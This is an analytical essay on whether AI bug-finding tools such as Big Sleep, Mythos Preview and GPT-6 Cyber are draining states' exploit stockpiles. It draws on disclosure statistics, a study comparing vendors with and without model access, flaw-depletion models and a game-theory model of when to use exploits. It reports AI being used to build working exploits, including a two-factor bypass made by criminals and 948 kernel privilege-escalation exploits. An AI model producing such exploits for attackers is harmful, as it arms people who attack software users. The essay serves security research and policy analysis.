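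In July 2025, Walker (2025) announced in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had found another, more important SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which was "known only to threat actors" and at risk of exploitation. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild. The flaw affects every SQLite version before 3.50.2. According to the SQLite maintainers' advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), an attacker who can run arbitrary SQL commands on the database might cause an integer overflow that makes the program read past the end of an array.

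In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the company's threat analysts had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not tell which flaw it was. The analysts passed what they had to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the flaw.

The flaw was real and its fix is public, but nobody outside Google can check that it was the one the attackers had. Google declined to name the attackers or describe the traces. If the traces pointed only to SQLite, Big Sleep could have found a different flaw in the same program, and the attackers would still have theirs. It is also hard to judge how much the flaw mattered. Google called it critical, but its severity score of 7.2 out of 10 puts it in the "high" band, one below critical. An attacker first needs a way to send commands to the database, so the flaw was probably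 one of several meant to be used together.

Even if Google matched the right flaw, it had a tip, so the case would show only that AI can find a flaw that attackers hold when defenders know roughly where to look. One repair would have removed one exploit, whereas the defenders in the browser example needed 1,000 repairs to remove one. But a directed search like this works only if attackers leave traces before they strike, and a stored, unused exploit leaves none. The case can't be used to estimate how often an undirected search finds a flaw that attackers hold.

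Google caught another zero-day before its planned use in May 2026, the exploit that criminals had built with AI to bypass two-factor authentication in an open-source tool for administering computers. Google's analysts had the exploit itself, so the flaw they identified was certainly the one the attackers held. The Next Web states that Google prevented a mass attack, but Google wrote only, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, that its discovery "may have prevented" one. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals had made errors that probably hindered them. Google credits its own counter-discovery work, which isn't evidence that an AI search of the tool's code would have found the flaw.

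Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how Chrome's security team now uses Gemini to find, sort and patch flaws. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years* (2026), two releases in June 2026 fixed 1,072 security bugs, against 1,036 in the previous 23 releases over two years. The total doesn't separate the finds of Big Sleep, which Google lists publicly, from those of other tools and people, or show how many of the bugs attackers had already found. Still, anyone holding a Chrome exploit had more reason to fear losing it in those two releases than in any from the previous two years.

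### What changed when large vendors got Mythos Preview

Mosk used the launch of Project Glasswing as a natural experiment. Thirteen American firms, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, got early access to Mythos Preview. Chinese firms could not get it at all, because Anthropic's terms already barred them. Mosk counted the flaws that each of the 13 firms and 267 Chinese firms published every month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch, and fitted the equation

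log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

where N is the number of flaws a firm published in a month, and access is 1 for a firm that has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for the fact that Microsoft always publishes more than a small router maker, and the month effect for changes that hit everyone. What is left, β, measures the effect of access, provided that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate.

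The estimate of β was 0.784, which means disclosures at the firms with access rose to about 2.2 times what they would otherwise have been. For an average firm that used to publish 29 flaws a month, that is about 36 more a month. When Mosk moved the launch date back a year as a check, the effect disappeared, as it should.

The estimated rise depends on which firms the Glasswing firms are compared with. It was only about 40% when measured against 26 large non-Chinese firms up to May 2026. These firms resemble the Glasswing firms more than a Chinese router maker does, but the comparison stops in May because some of them may have got access in June. Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's older models either, so part of the rise measured against them may come from those models. The rise attributable to Mythos Preview in that comparison is about 63% after allowing for the release of Claude Opus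 4.6 in February.

For an arsenal, the kind of flaw matters as much as the number. Mosk ran the same comparison for several types, and the coefficients translate into these increases:

| Type of flaw | Increase relative to Chinese firms |
| --- | --- |
| All | 119% |
| Memory errors, which AI finds most easily | 90% |
| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks | 105% |
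| Flaws with high impact | 151% |
| Flaws that a remote attacker can use without an account or the victim's help | 111% |
| Flaws present in many releases of the product | 79% |

The increase was not concentrated in memory errors and minor bugs, as it should have been if AI found only shallow flaws that no intelligence service would keep. The flaws present in many releases are probably the closest to what an arsenal holds, since Mosk uses the number of releases as a stand-in for how long a flaw had survived. These flaws rose somewhat less than the rest, but the margins of error are too wide to draw much from the difference.

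### A smaller share of zero-days, but not clearly fewer

Mosk then looked at how many of the published flaws attackers used, using dates from CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues of exploited flaws. The table shows the change at the Glasswing firms in percentage points, with the level before the launch in brackets.

| Share of published flaws | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
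| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited within one month | −0.92 (from 1.42%) | −0.61 (from 1.64%), not significant |
| Exploited within three months | −0.78 (from 1.73%), not significant | −1.24 (from 1.89%) |
| Already under attack when published | −0.85 (from 1.20%) | −0.87 (from 1.42%) |

The zero-day share, in the last row, fell by about 70% on one comparison and 60% on the other. But the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The fall in the share is therefore not enough to show that AI is finding attackers' flaws before they can use them.

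Dilution explains the fall in the zero-day share. Before the launch, the 13 firms published about 380 flaws a month, and four or five of those were already under attack. If that number stays the same while the firms publish 2.2 times as many flaws, the zero-day share falls by 55% even though attackers have lost nothing. In Mosk's estimate that gives more weight to the firms that publish most, disclosures roughly tripled. Dilution would then cut the share by 68%, which is nearly all of the measured fall, though the match is rough because the periods differ slightly. Mosk gives a good reason to expect this effect. Many zero-days are discovered when someone notices an attack, but a company that scans its own code finds flaws without that warning, so adding thousands of them to the total lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

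If defenders were finding and repairing flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. Mosk's central estimate is a fall of 29%, but the 95% range implied by its standard error runs from a fall of 73% to a rise of 84%, so the result is consistent with either a large fall or a large increase in zero-day attacks. This comparison uses the large non-Chinese firms and therefore ends in May 2026, only two months after the launch.

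More months of data would help, but slowly. The Glasswing firms have about four zero-days a month, or 24 in six months. If attacks are independent, chance alone can easily move that total up or down by about ten. Pre-emption would have to cut zero-days by around 40% to show clearly in a six-month count, and by around 70% to show clearly in a two-month count.

Any effect should also be delayed, because attackers had mostly developed the zero-days they used between April and September before Mythos Preview came out. Repairs are arriving slowly too. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, a small fraction of the 10,000 serious flaws from Glasswing's first month.

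Mosk concludes that attackers were not using the added flaws, and that this is the premise of pre-emption, not pre-emption itself. That seems right, but attackers may not have been using a flaw either because they had never found it or because they were saving an exploit for it. If they had never found it, the repair removes an exploit they might have built later, which lowers future replenishment of the arsenal. If they were saving an exploit, the repair destroys part of their existing stock, which speeds up turnover. In both cases, the public record shows only a flaw, a patch and no attack.

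The added flaws looked about as useful to attackers as earlier ones, which makes it harder to believe that attackers never had them. A public forecasting system that scores how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw gave both groups about the same scores. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick only the most rewarding flaws.

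### Where the outside bug hunters went

Another way to estimate the overlap is to look at outside researchers who sell the flaws they find to vendors. Like attackers, they search other people's products, and they did not have Mythos Preview. If the vendors' AI was finding the flaws that these researchers would have found, it was probably finding some of the attackers' flaws too.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were no more likely than before to go a month without a credit, so they seem to have moved to other vendors' code rather than quit.

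This fits the idea that AI was finding their flaws first, but other results in the study are evidence against a large overlap between what the firms' AI finds and what outsiders find. Reports to the Glasswing firms from all outsiders, including newcomers, rose from about 18 to 54 per firm per month, while reports from the firms' own teams rose from 4 to 32. If the firms' AI had been finding most of the flaws that outsiders could find, the outsiders' total should have dropped. However, some newcomers were presumably using public AI models, which would raise their output even if the overlap was large. The regulars may also have left because they expected lower rewards, even if the AI never found a flaw before they did. Part of their decline may predate the launch, since their reports on Glasswing code were already gradually falling in 2025.

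The move spreads some searching to products whose makers lack the best models, so the flaws that attackers exploit in those products become slightly more likely to be found. But the shift is small. For the 981 researchers who had done more than half their work on Glasswing code, the drop comes to about one flaw per researcher every two years, or roughly 490 a year in total. The Glasswing firms were publishing nearly that many extra flaws every month.

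### The latest counts of zero-days

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), from the end of September, covers all vendors. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 the year before. Greig's news report *Google* (2026) gives totals of 127 exploited flaws for all of 2025 and 141 for the first eight months of 2026.

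Zero-days account for the smaller part of that rise, going from 8 to 11 a month while n-days more than doubled. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patches and adapt published exploit code than to look for new flaws.

August 2026 had 22 zero-days, far more than the other months. If the monthly average of 11 includes August, the other seven months averaged about nine, only slightly more than in 2025. The August figure could be chance or the start of a trend. Before then, the numbers had been fairly steady for years. Google counted 90 in 2025, not far below the record of 100, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026).

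VulnCheck counts exploited flaws more broadly and gets higher numbers. Its *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had used 23.4% of these on or before the day the flaw was published, which is about 116 flaws, or 19 a month. In 2025 the share was 28.9% of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck (2026) had added to its catalogue, or about 21 a month. So by the middle of 2026, VulnCheck's count was slightly down, while the other count was slightly up. Neither shows the clear fall that widespread pre-emption would produce or, before August, the surge that would suggest attackers were emptying newly filled stockpiles.

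In these counts too, newly exploited flaws have fallen relative to new disclosures. VulnCheck puts their number at 1.4% of new disclosures, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Rapid7 (2026), another security firm, found that disclosures of serious flaws doubled to 8,539 in the second quarter of 2026, while the number newly exploited stayed at about 40.

VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the rate for all flaws. Only one of the 14 was among the 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing. Garrity takes this as evidence that AI is helping defenders strengthen software more than it is helping attackers find flaws first. The figure of 14 is less useful for measuring how many flaws attackers already had when the AI found them, because it includes any that attackers picked up afterwards.

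In early 2026 an AI agent, Hacktron AI, found on its own a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software that let attackers run commands without logging in. Within four days of disclosure Google saw one group exploiting it, and five more groups followed within a week. If none of them had the flaw before, the AI's discovery removed nothing from their arsenals and gave each an n-day exploit to use until customers patched.

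### Where AI looks and where attackers attack

AI finds flaws most easily in open-source code and among memory errors, but many of the flaws attackers use are of other kinds. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The largest group was in content management systems, which run websites, with 163, followed by network edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, with 68, and operating systems with 44. In Google's 2026 data, edge and security appliances accounted for 14% of exploited flaws. In late September Citrix fixed two flaws in its NetScaler gateways that attackers were already using. The BeyondTrust flaw and the one behind the criminals' two-factor bypass weren't memory errors either.

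The flaws that AI finds are fairly dangerous on average. Mascellino reports that half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of the AI-discovered flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. Only about 3% of each group rated higher than medium, so AI's finds don't include a larger share of the flaws most useful for an arsenal. Google thinks the differences between the groups mostly reflect where people point their AI agents, and adds that public records miss many AI finds.

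Companies can search their own closed products for flaws because they have the source code. Glasswing firms make many of the most valuable targets. Mosk lists the average number of flaws that each firm published per month, and a selection of these figures shows how unevenly the extra searching is spread across firms.

| Vendor | Typical targets | Mythos Preview from April 2026 | Jan 2024 to Mar 2026 | Apr to May 2026 | Jun to Sep 2026 |
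| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Android, Chrome | Yes | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | Windows | Yes | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Apple | iPhones, Macs | Yes | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Cisco | Network equipment | Yes | 28 | 30 | 75 |
| Qualcomm | Phone chips | No | 21 | 14 | 16 |
| Fortinet | Firewalls | No | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| Juniper Networks | Network equipment | No | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Huawei | Phones, network equipment | No | 19 | 16 | 12 |

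On these numbers, searches with access to the source code are finding many more flaws than before in Chrome, Android and Windows, and somewhat more in iPhones. A state that relies on exploits for Fortinet firewalls or Qualcomm chips has seen no such increase in those products. Oracle is one exception, since its disclosures rose from 28 a month to 719 even though it was not a launch partner. Published flaws are only part of what a company finds, so a flat count could hide a lot of unpublished work.

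The pattern probably affects states differently. Chinese and Russian companies can't use Mythos Preview to search their own products, so an American exploit for a Huawei router should last longer than a Chinese exploit for Windows. But the American advantage is limited, because people in China and Russia use American software too.

Even in the same product, two searches may not find the same flaws. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a study by the security vendor Contrast Security in which AI tools agreed on one finding in twenty. If those findings were mostly real, a defender's tool could search the same code as an attacker and still miss most of the attacker's flaws. If many were false alarms, the low agreement would be weak evidence about real flaws, since there is no reason to expect two tools to make the same mistake. As a vendor, Contrast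 Security also has an interest in how its competitors look.

### Observed attacks are a poor sample of secret stocks

All of these counts cover exploits that someone used and someone else noticed. The number of zero-days that investigators see in a year is roughly

S × u × c

where S is the number of zero-day exploits that attackers hold, u the share they use in a year, and c the share of those that investigators catch. A holder with 69 exploits that uses a fifth of them, and gets caught with a quarter of those, adds three or four to the public count. If AI-assisted repairs cut its stock in half and it used two fifths of what was left, the public count would be the same. The jump in August 2026 could likewise mean larger stocks, heavier use or better detection. Google Threat Intelligence Group itself warns that its yearly count may not include all zero-day exploitation.

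The exploits that get caught aren't typical of the rest. Criminals who attack thousands of companies at once attract attention, and VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks were first discovered through zero-day attacks. But an intelligence service that uses a phone exploit against a few people may go unnoticed for years. In VulnCheck's data, the number of flaws linked to named state-sponsored groups fell by 13% in 2025, with Chinese-linked ones rising and Iranian-linked ones falling. It's impossible to tell from the count whether those states used fewer exploits, hid them better or escaped attribution.

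Detection also depends on where the victims are. Among exploited flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, the typical one in a Glasswing firm's product had evidence of an attack by the day of publication. For flaws in Chinese products, Mosk found that the first evidence came a median of 175 days after publication. CISA, which looks mainly at American government networks, listed 72% of the exploited flaws in Glasswing firms' products and 6% of those in Chinese products. An arsenal aimed at Chinese equipment would therefore be much harder to see in Western data than one aimed at Windows.

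The dates are also a problem because they record when an attack became public, not when it began. Suppose a state had secretly used a flaw for three years before a vendor's AI found it in May 2026, and in July investigators published evidence of the earlier attacks from old logs. The AI would clearly have found a flaw that an attacker held, but Mosk's data would list the case as an n-day attack that followed disclosure.

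## Will the supply of flaws run out?

Holders of exploits can replace any they lose to AI-assisted repairs as long as usable flaws remain. If AI removes most of the flaws that have built up over decades and few new ones appear, arsenals will shrink once and stay small. If new flaws keep appearing, exploits will expire sooner, but holders can keep replacing them. Or there may be so many flaws that removing thousands makes little difference.

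The evidence so far varies by program. AI searches of curl have found little. Firefox has the best public record of repeated searches, and its developers were still fixing more than a hundred flaws in a single release six months after its largest clean-up.

### A pool that drains and refills

The formula for the stock of exploits also works for the flaws in a product. If programmers add g flaws a year and defenders repair them at a yearly rate of f per flaw, the number of flaws settles at g/f. With 120 new flaws a year and an f of 0.12, it settles at 1,000, and defenders then repair 120 flaws a year.

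Suppose AI raises f to 0.6. Defenders repair about 480 flaws in the first year and 320 in the second. Annual repairs then drift back to 120 as the pool shrinks towards 200. The average flaw would now last 1.7 years instead of 8.3, though someone counting only repairs might conclude that the effect of AI had worn off.

The arsenal shrinks for two reasons. A holder that finds 1% of the flaws each year used to find 10 and now finds only 2. If defenders are as likely to repair its flaws as any others, its depletion rate also rises, from 0.145 to 0.625, and its stock falls from 69 exploits to about 3. Searching five times as hard would bring its finds back to 10 a year, but its stock would recover only to 16. If programmers stopped adding flaws, the pool would eventually empty and searching harder would not replenish the arsenal.

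### Sparse or dense

In 2014 Schneier asked in *The Atlantic* whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Geer (2014), in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, quotes a speech on the question. Fixing one flaw removes a sixth of the ways into a program that has six, but makes no detectable difference to a program that has 6,000.

Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy up the whole market. Under his plan, the government would offer ten times any competing bid and publish every flaw it bought. The high prices would draw more people into searching for them, and publication would wipe out rivals' stockpiles. If flaws were plentiful, the plan would only raise costs for vendors and taxpayers.

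The density of flaws also affects how quickly existing exploits stop working. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026. If Firefox had 1,000 flaws and Mozilla was equally likely to fix any of them, the holder of an exploit for one had a 42% chance of losing it that month. If Firefox had 10,000, the chance was 4%.

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for signs that the supply of flaws was shrinking. If people are using up a fixed supply of flaws in a release, they should find fewer as it gets older. Rescorla followed Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 and found no reliable decline in the rate of discovery for any of them.

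Pooling 1,391 flaws from many programs did produce a downward curve. Rescorla gives the half-life as 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, while the fitted constant implies 2.8. The curve probably overstates the decline, because the data covered only 1997 to 2002, which was too short for old flaws to turn up in programs released late in that period. Severe flaws, which an arsenal is more likely to contain, declined slightly more slowly than the rest.

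Rescorla used this result to question whether researchers should disclose the flaws they find. Disclosure sets off attacks on machines that have not installed the patch, at a cost C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is a probability p that an attacker finds the flaw independently. That adds a period of secret attacks, at a cost C_priv, before the public ones. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost only if

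p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If p is 10%, the secret attacks would have to cost more than nine times as much as the public ones. When flaws are dense, two people searching the same program rarely find the same one, so p is small and stored exploits are fairly safe from collisions.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) repeated the test on OpenBSD with better data, tracing each flaw to the version that introduced it. They counted 87 flaws already in the code in May 1998 that people found over the next seven and a half years. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that people had found about 68% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42.

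The fall might partly reflect less searching, since Ozment and Schechter had no measure of effort. It was also slow, as finding the first half of the 87 flaws took at least 2.6 years. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* had used a smaller data set and predicted an earlier and faster decline. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both became more secure with age. These studies suggest that people do use up the flaws in old code, but over many years.

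### How quickly a search dries up

Lohn and Jackson describe the pace of discovery with a power law:

R = C × t^(−α)

R is the number of new flaws found per week after t weeks of searching. C reflects how many flaws the searcher finds at the start, and α how quickly the easy finds dry up. Counting from the end of week 1 to week T, the total is

S = C/(1 − α) × (T^(1−α) − 1)

The total levels off at no more than C/(α − 1) if α is above 1, but grows without limit if α is below 1.

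Experiments with simple fuzzers gave an α between 2 and 4. For the people in a bug-bounty programme, taken as a group, it was about 0.4. Lohn and Jackson estimate C at about 85.5 for a fuzzer run on FFmpeg, which corresponds to an α of 3, and at about 6 for the bounty hunters. With those values, the formula gives these totals:

| Time searching | Simple fuzzer | Bounty hunters |
| --- | --- | --- |
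| 4 weeks | 40 | 13 |
| 16 weeks | 43 | 43 |
| 1 year | 43 | 97 |
| 10 years | 43 | 416 |

The fuzzer makes nearly all its discoveries in the first month. The bounty hunters catch up after about 16 weeks and are still finding flaws ten years later. The two searches covered different software, so the shapes of the curves matter more than the exact numbers.

AI could make a search faster or more inventive. A faster search that had the bounty hunters' α but did ten weeks of their work every week would find about 390 flaws in the first year, only four times as many as they do. A more inventive search that started at their pace but had an α of 0.04 would find about 270 in the first year and overtake the faster search after about three years. Lohn and Jackson warn that an inventive searcher could be bad for defenders because it keeps finding flaws to repair and exploit. A fast search that soon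 levels off may be more useful for removing flaws from a product before release.

The number of flaws in any program is finite, so even an inventive search must eventually slow down. When a search levels off, though, the searcher may only have run out of new methods to try, and flaws may remain.

### Searching Firefox again and again

Fuzzers had tested Firefox for years before AI agents searched it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes some of the flaws the fuzzers had missed. One appears when a web page adds more than 65,535 rows to a table in a particular way, which overflows a 16-bit field. Another, in the code that transforms XML documents, was 20 years old.

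| Fixes or report | Search | Flaws | High severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, over two weeks | 22 | 14 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, fixes in Firefox 150 | 271 | 180 |
| October 2026 | All sources, fixes in Firefox 159 | 167 | 108 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | |

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 14 severe flaws from the first round equalled almost a fifth of all those Mozilla fixed in 2025. The 180 from the second round were therefore about two and a half times that year's total.

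The stronger model explains only part of this jump. Between the two rounds, Mozilla built its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Mozilla based it on its fuzzing system and, as in Anthropic's set-up, ran many copies of the model, each of which tested whether the possible flaws it found were real. Opus 4.6 found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws with this harness before Mozilla switched to Mythos Preview.

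Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Outsiders had reported 41 of the 423. Mozilla's breakdown implies that its AI searches found about 345 and older techniques such as fuzzing about 37.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not yet found all of them.

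The supply of flaws in Firefox still hadn't run out by October. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws, 65% of them high severity, about the same share as in April. According to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Mozilla used to group the memory errors it found itself under a single advisory and now publishes one for each. Advisory counts from before and after that change can't be compared directly, but counts of individual bugs can. Firefox 150 fixed at least 316 bugs from all sources, so the October figure is roughly half as large. But Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, so the number of fixes per week has fallen less sharply, and perhaps not at all.

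In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had found 81 more flaws in Firefox. Mozilla had been searching the browser with AI for months. Some of the 81 may be among the fixes in Firefox 159, so adding the last two rows of the table could count them twice.

### Why these counts don't give a total

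Biologists can estimate the number of frogs in a pond without catching them all. Geer suggested adapting their methods to estimate the number of flaws in software, in an essay linked from Schneier on Security's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015). Several independent teams could search the same program, or researchers could track how quickly patches remove flaws.

A simple version of the removal method assumes that two searches each find the same share of the flaws that are left. If the first finds n₁, which defenders repair, and the second finds n₂, the original number was

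N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

If one search finds 271 flaws and the next finds 81, the formula gives a total of 387, of which about 35 would remain after the second search. That estimate is plainly too low, because Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April alone. For the searches that found 22 and then 271, the formula gives a negative number. It works only if the searches are equally good and nobody adds new flaws between them, and the Firefox searches don't meet either condition.

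The number of known flaws also depends on how much effort goes into finding them, so a low count may only mean that few people have looked. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that after Heartbleed drew attention to OpenSSL in 2014, the number of code changes per month had tripled by the end of 2016, and developers had found and fixed 91 flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, likewise found that the number of people fixing flaws in Mozilla's code changed in proportion to the number of fixes, though more flaws may also bring in more people.

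### Other code that AI has searched

In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, a thousand runs of Mythos Preview produced several dozen findings, the best known being a 27-year-old flaw. MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos* counts only that flaw when it argues that the supply is finite because the model found one and not a thousand. Several dozen is still a small number for an entire operating system. It would fit the slow decline that Ozment and Schechter measured, although the total doesn't show how many of the findings are real security flaws in code from 1998.

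curl looks closer to exhausted, at least for the models that have searched it, since Mythos Preview's five "confirmed" findings came down to one minor flaw. But curl is a far smaller program than a browser, so there is less room for flaws to hide.

In the newest figures for the Linux kernel, EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known flaws and built 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user greater control of the machine. Even if new kernel flaws became hard to find, a state could still stockpile known ones like these (n-days).

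### What a stronger model reopens

A single search turns up the easy flaws first, and each further flaw takes more work. A stronger model can then search the same code and easily find some flaws that its predecessor could not. If such a model arrives every few months, defenders could see a steady stream of discoveries even though each model runs into diminishing returns.

Whether the supply is running out therefore depends on whether these bursts get smaller. The fall from 271 flaws to 81 in Firefox is consistent with shrinking bursts, but the two searches used different companies' models and harnesses, may have used very different amounts of computing, and were separated by months of other repairs. There is too little evidence to estimate an α for AI.

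Flaws can also be nearly exhausted for one searcher and plentiful for another. If Mozilla has repaired everything that Mythos Preview can find, a state that gets an equally capable model six months later will find little in the same code. MTS makes this argument for giving defenders a head start. The 81 flaws from GPT-6 Cyber suggest a weakness in the argument, because another company's model may find flaws that the defender's model missed, even if it is no stronger overall. States with weak models will probably run short of new exploits first, while those with models as good as the defenders' may still find enough to restock.

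### Flaws in new code

Old code can only run out of flaws if programmers leave it alone. Of the 140 flaws in Ozment and Schechter's study, 53, or 38%, entered OpenBSD after the study began. In the first four years after each release, people reported 5.8 flaws per million lines in the original code and 6.2 per million in the code that the next seven versions added or changed, so the newer code was apparently no safer. The second figure is probably too low, because renamed files inflated the count of new lines. Shi and colleagues, who studied a much longer record, also conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

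AI lets programmers produce more code, which adds flaws unless the code is safer or someone catches the mistakes before release. Geer already had doubts about machine-written code in 2014. Colleagues had described web applications of more than two gigabytes, with 20,000 variables, that only a machine could have written. Geer thought machine-made flaws might change the case for buying up all flaws, but could not say whether they would strengthen or weaken it.

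Mozilla plans to have AI check each change before it is added to Firefox's code. If programmers write three times as much code with the same density of flaws, and these checks catch 80% of the new flaws, the number reaching users will fall by 40%. If the checks catch only half, the number will rise by 50%. The checks may also work less well on AI-written code, because a model that makes a mistake while writing may overlook the same mistake while reviewing. Those flaws would stay in the product until someone searched it with a different or stronger model.

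### Removing whole classes of flaws

Developers can also reduce the supply of flaws by making certain mistakes impossible. Memory-safe languages such as Rust have rules and checks that prevent most memory errors. Rewriting Firefox's old code in such a language would remove many of its high-severity flaws, since Mozilla bases that rating largely on signs of memory errors.

The benefit would be smaller elsewhere. *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, an informal count, found that most of OpenBSD's security bugs were not memory errors. Some memory errors would also survive a rewrite. In one of the Firefox flaws, a mistaken comparison made the browser's compiler leave out a step that prepares an object in memory. The mistake was in the compiler's logic, so the compiler could have produced the same unsafe code even if it had been written in Rust.

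Changes to a program's design can block other routes of attack. In recent years, security researchers had reported several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze these templates in the privileged part of the browser instead of fixing each flaw separately. Its logs show that the AI models tried this route many times and failed.

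Rewriting code by hand has been slow. After seven and a half years, at least 61% of OpenBSD's code was still the same as in 1998. If AI can translate old code much faster without adding new mistakes, a rewrite could make stored exploits that depend on the old code useless, even if no defender had found the flaws.

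## How do states and brokers act when exploits may not last?

An intelligence agency can lose an exploit even if no defender is looking for the flaw, either by using the exploit and getting caught or by reporting the flaw to the vendor. Whether it uses the exploit or reports the flaw depends partly on how long it expects the exploit to last. AI can therefore speed up turnover by leading holders to expect their exploits to stop working sooner, even before it has found any of the flaws they hold.

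### When an exploit is worth using

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled the choice between using an exploit now and saving it. Each year the holder sees the current stakes, meaning what it would gain by using the exploit that year. It doesn't know next year's stakes, only how likely each level is. Two probabilities describe the exploit:

- Stealth (S) is the chance that the exploit still works next year if the holder uses it now.
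- Persistence (P) is the chance that it still works next year if the holder leaves it unused.

The holder picks a threshold T and uses the exploit in any year when the stakes reach it. If q is the chance of that happening, G the average gain when it does, and w a discount factor for gains a year away, the exploit's value V is

V = q × (G + wSV) + (1 − q) × wPV

The first part covers years of use, when the holder gains G and keeps the exploit with probability S. The second covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives

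V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

In Axelrod and Iliev's main example, the stakes follow the roll of a die, from 1 to 6. The discount factor is 0.9, and using an exploit halves its chance of surviving the year, so S is half of P. With a persistence of 0.9 and a threshold of 3, the holder acts in four years out of six and gains 4.5 on average, so qG is 3. The bottom of the fraction is 0.19 + 0.27 = 0.46, and the exploit is worth 3/0.46, or 6.52. The same calculation for the other thresholds, and for a persistence of 0.4, gives these values:

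| Use the exploit when stakes are at least | Value at persistence 0.9 | Value at persistence 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3.88 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 5.64 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 6.37 | 3.42 |
| 3 | **6.52** | 3.95 |
| 2 | 6.32 | 4.22 |
| 1 | 5.88 | **4.27** |

When persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the best stakes threshold for using an exploit falls from 3 to 1. A holder that used to hold the exploit back in a third of years should now use it at once, whatever the stakes.

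The equation also gives a simpler rule: a state should use the exploit when the current stakes exceed w(P − S)V, the future value that using it puts at risk. This threshold is 2.64 at a persistence of 0.9, so a roll of 3 is enough, but it falls to 0.77 at a persistence of 0.4, so any roll is enough.

RAND's loss rate of 13.5% a year corresponds to a persistence of about 0.87, at which the best threshold is still 3. A fivefold rise in depletion would lower persistence to 0.48, at which thresholds of 1 and 2 are almost equally good.

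Using an exploit also adds to turnover. At a persistence of 0.9, an exploit that stays in storage has a 10% chance of being lost within a year, compared with 40% under the best policy, which has a threshold of 3. If persistence drops to 0.4 and the holder keeps its old threshold, the chance rises to 73%. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises it only to 80%. In this example, the holder's reaction adds much less to turnover than the drop in persistence does.

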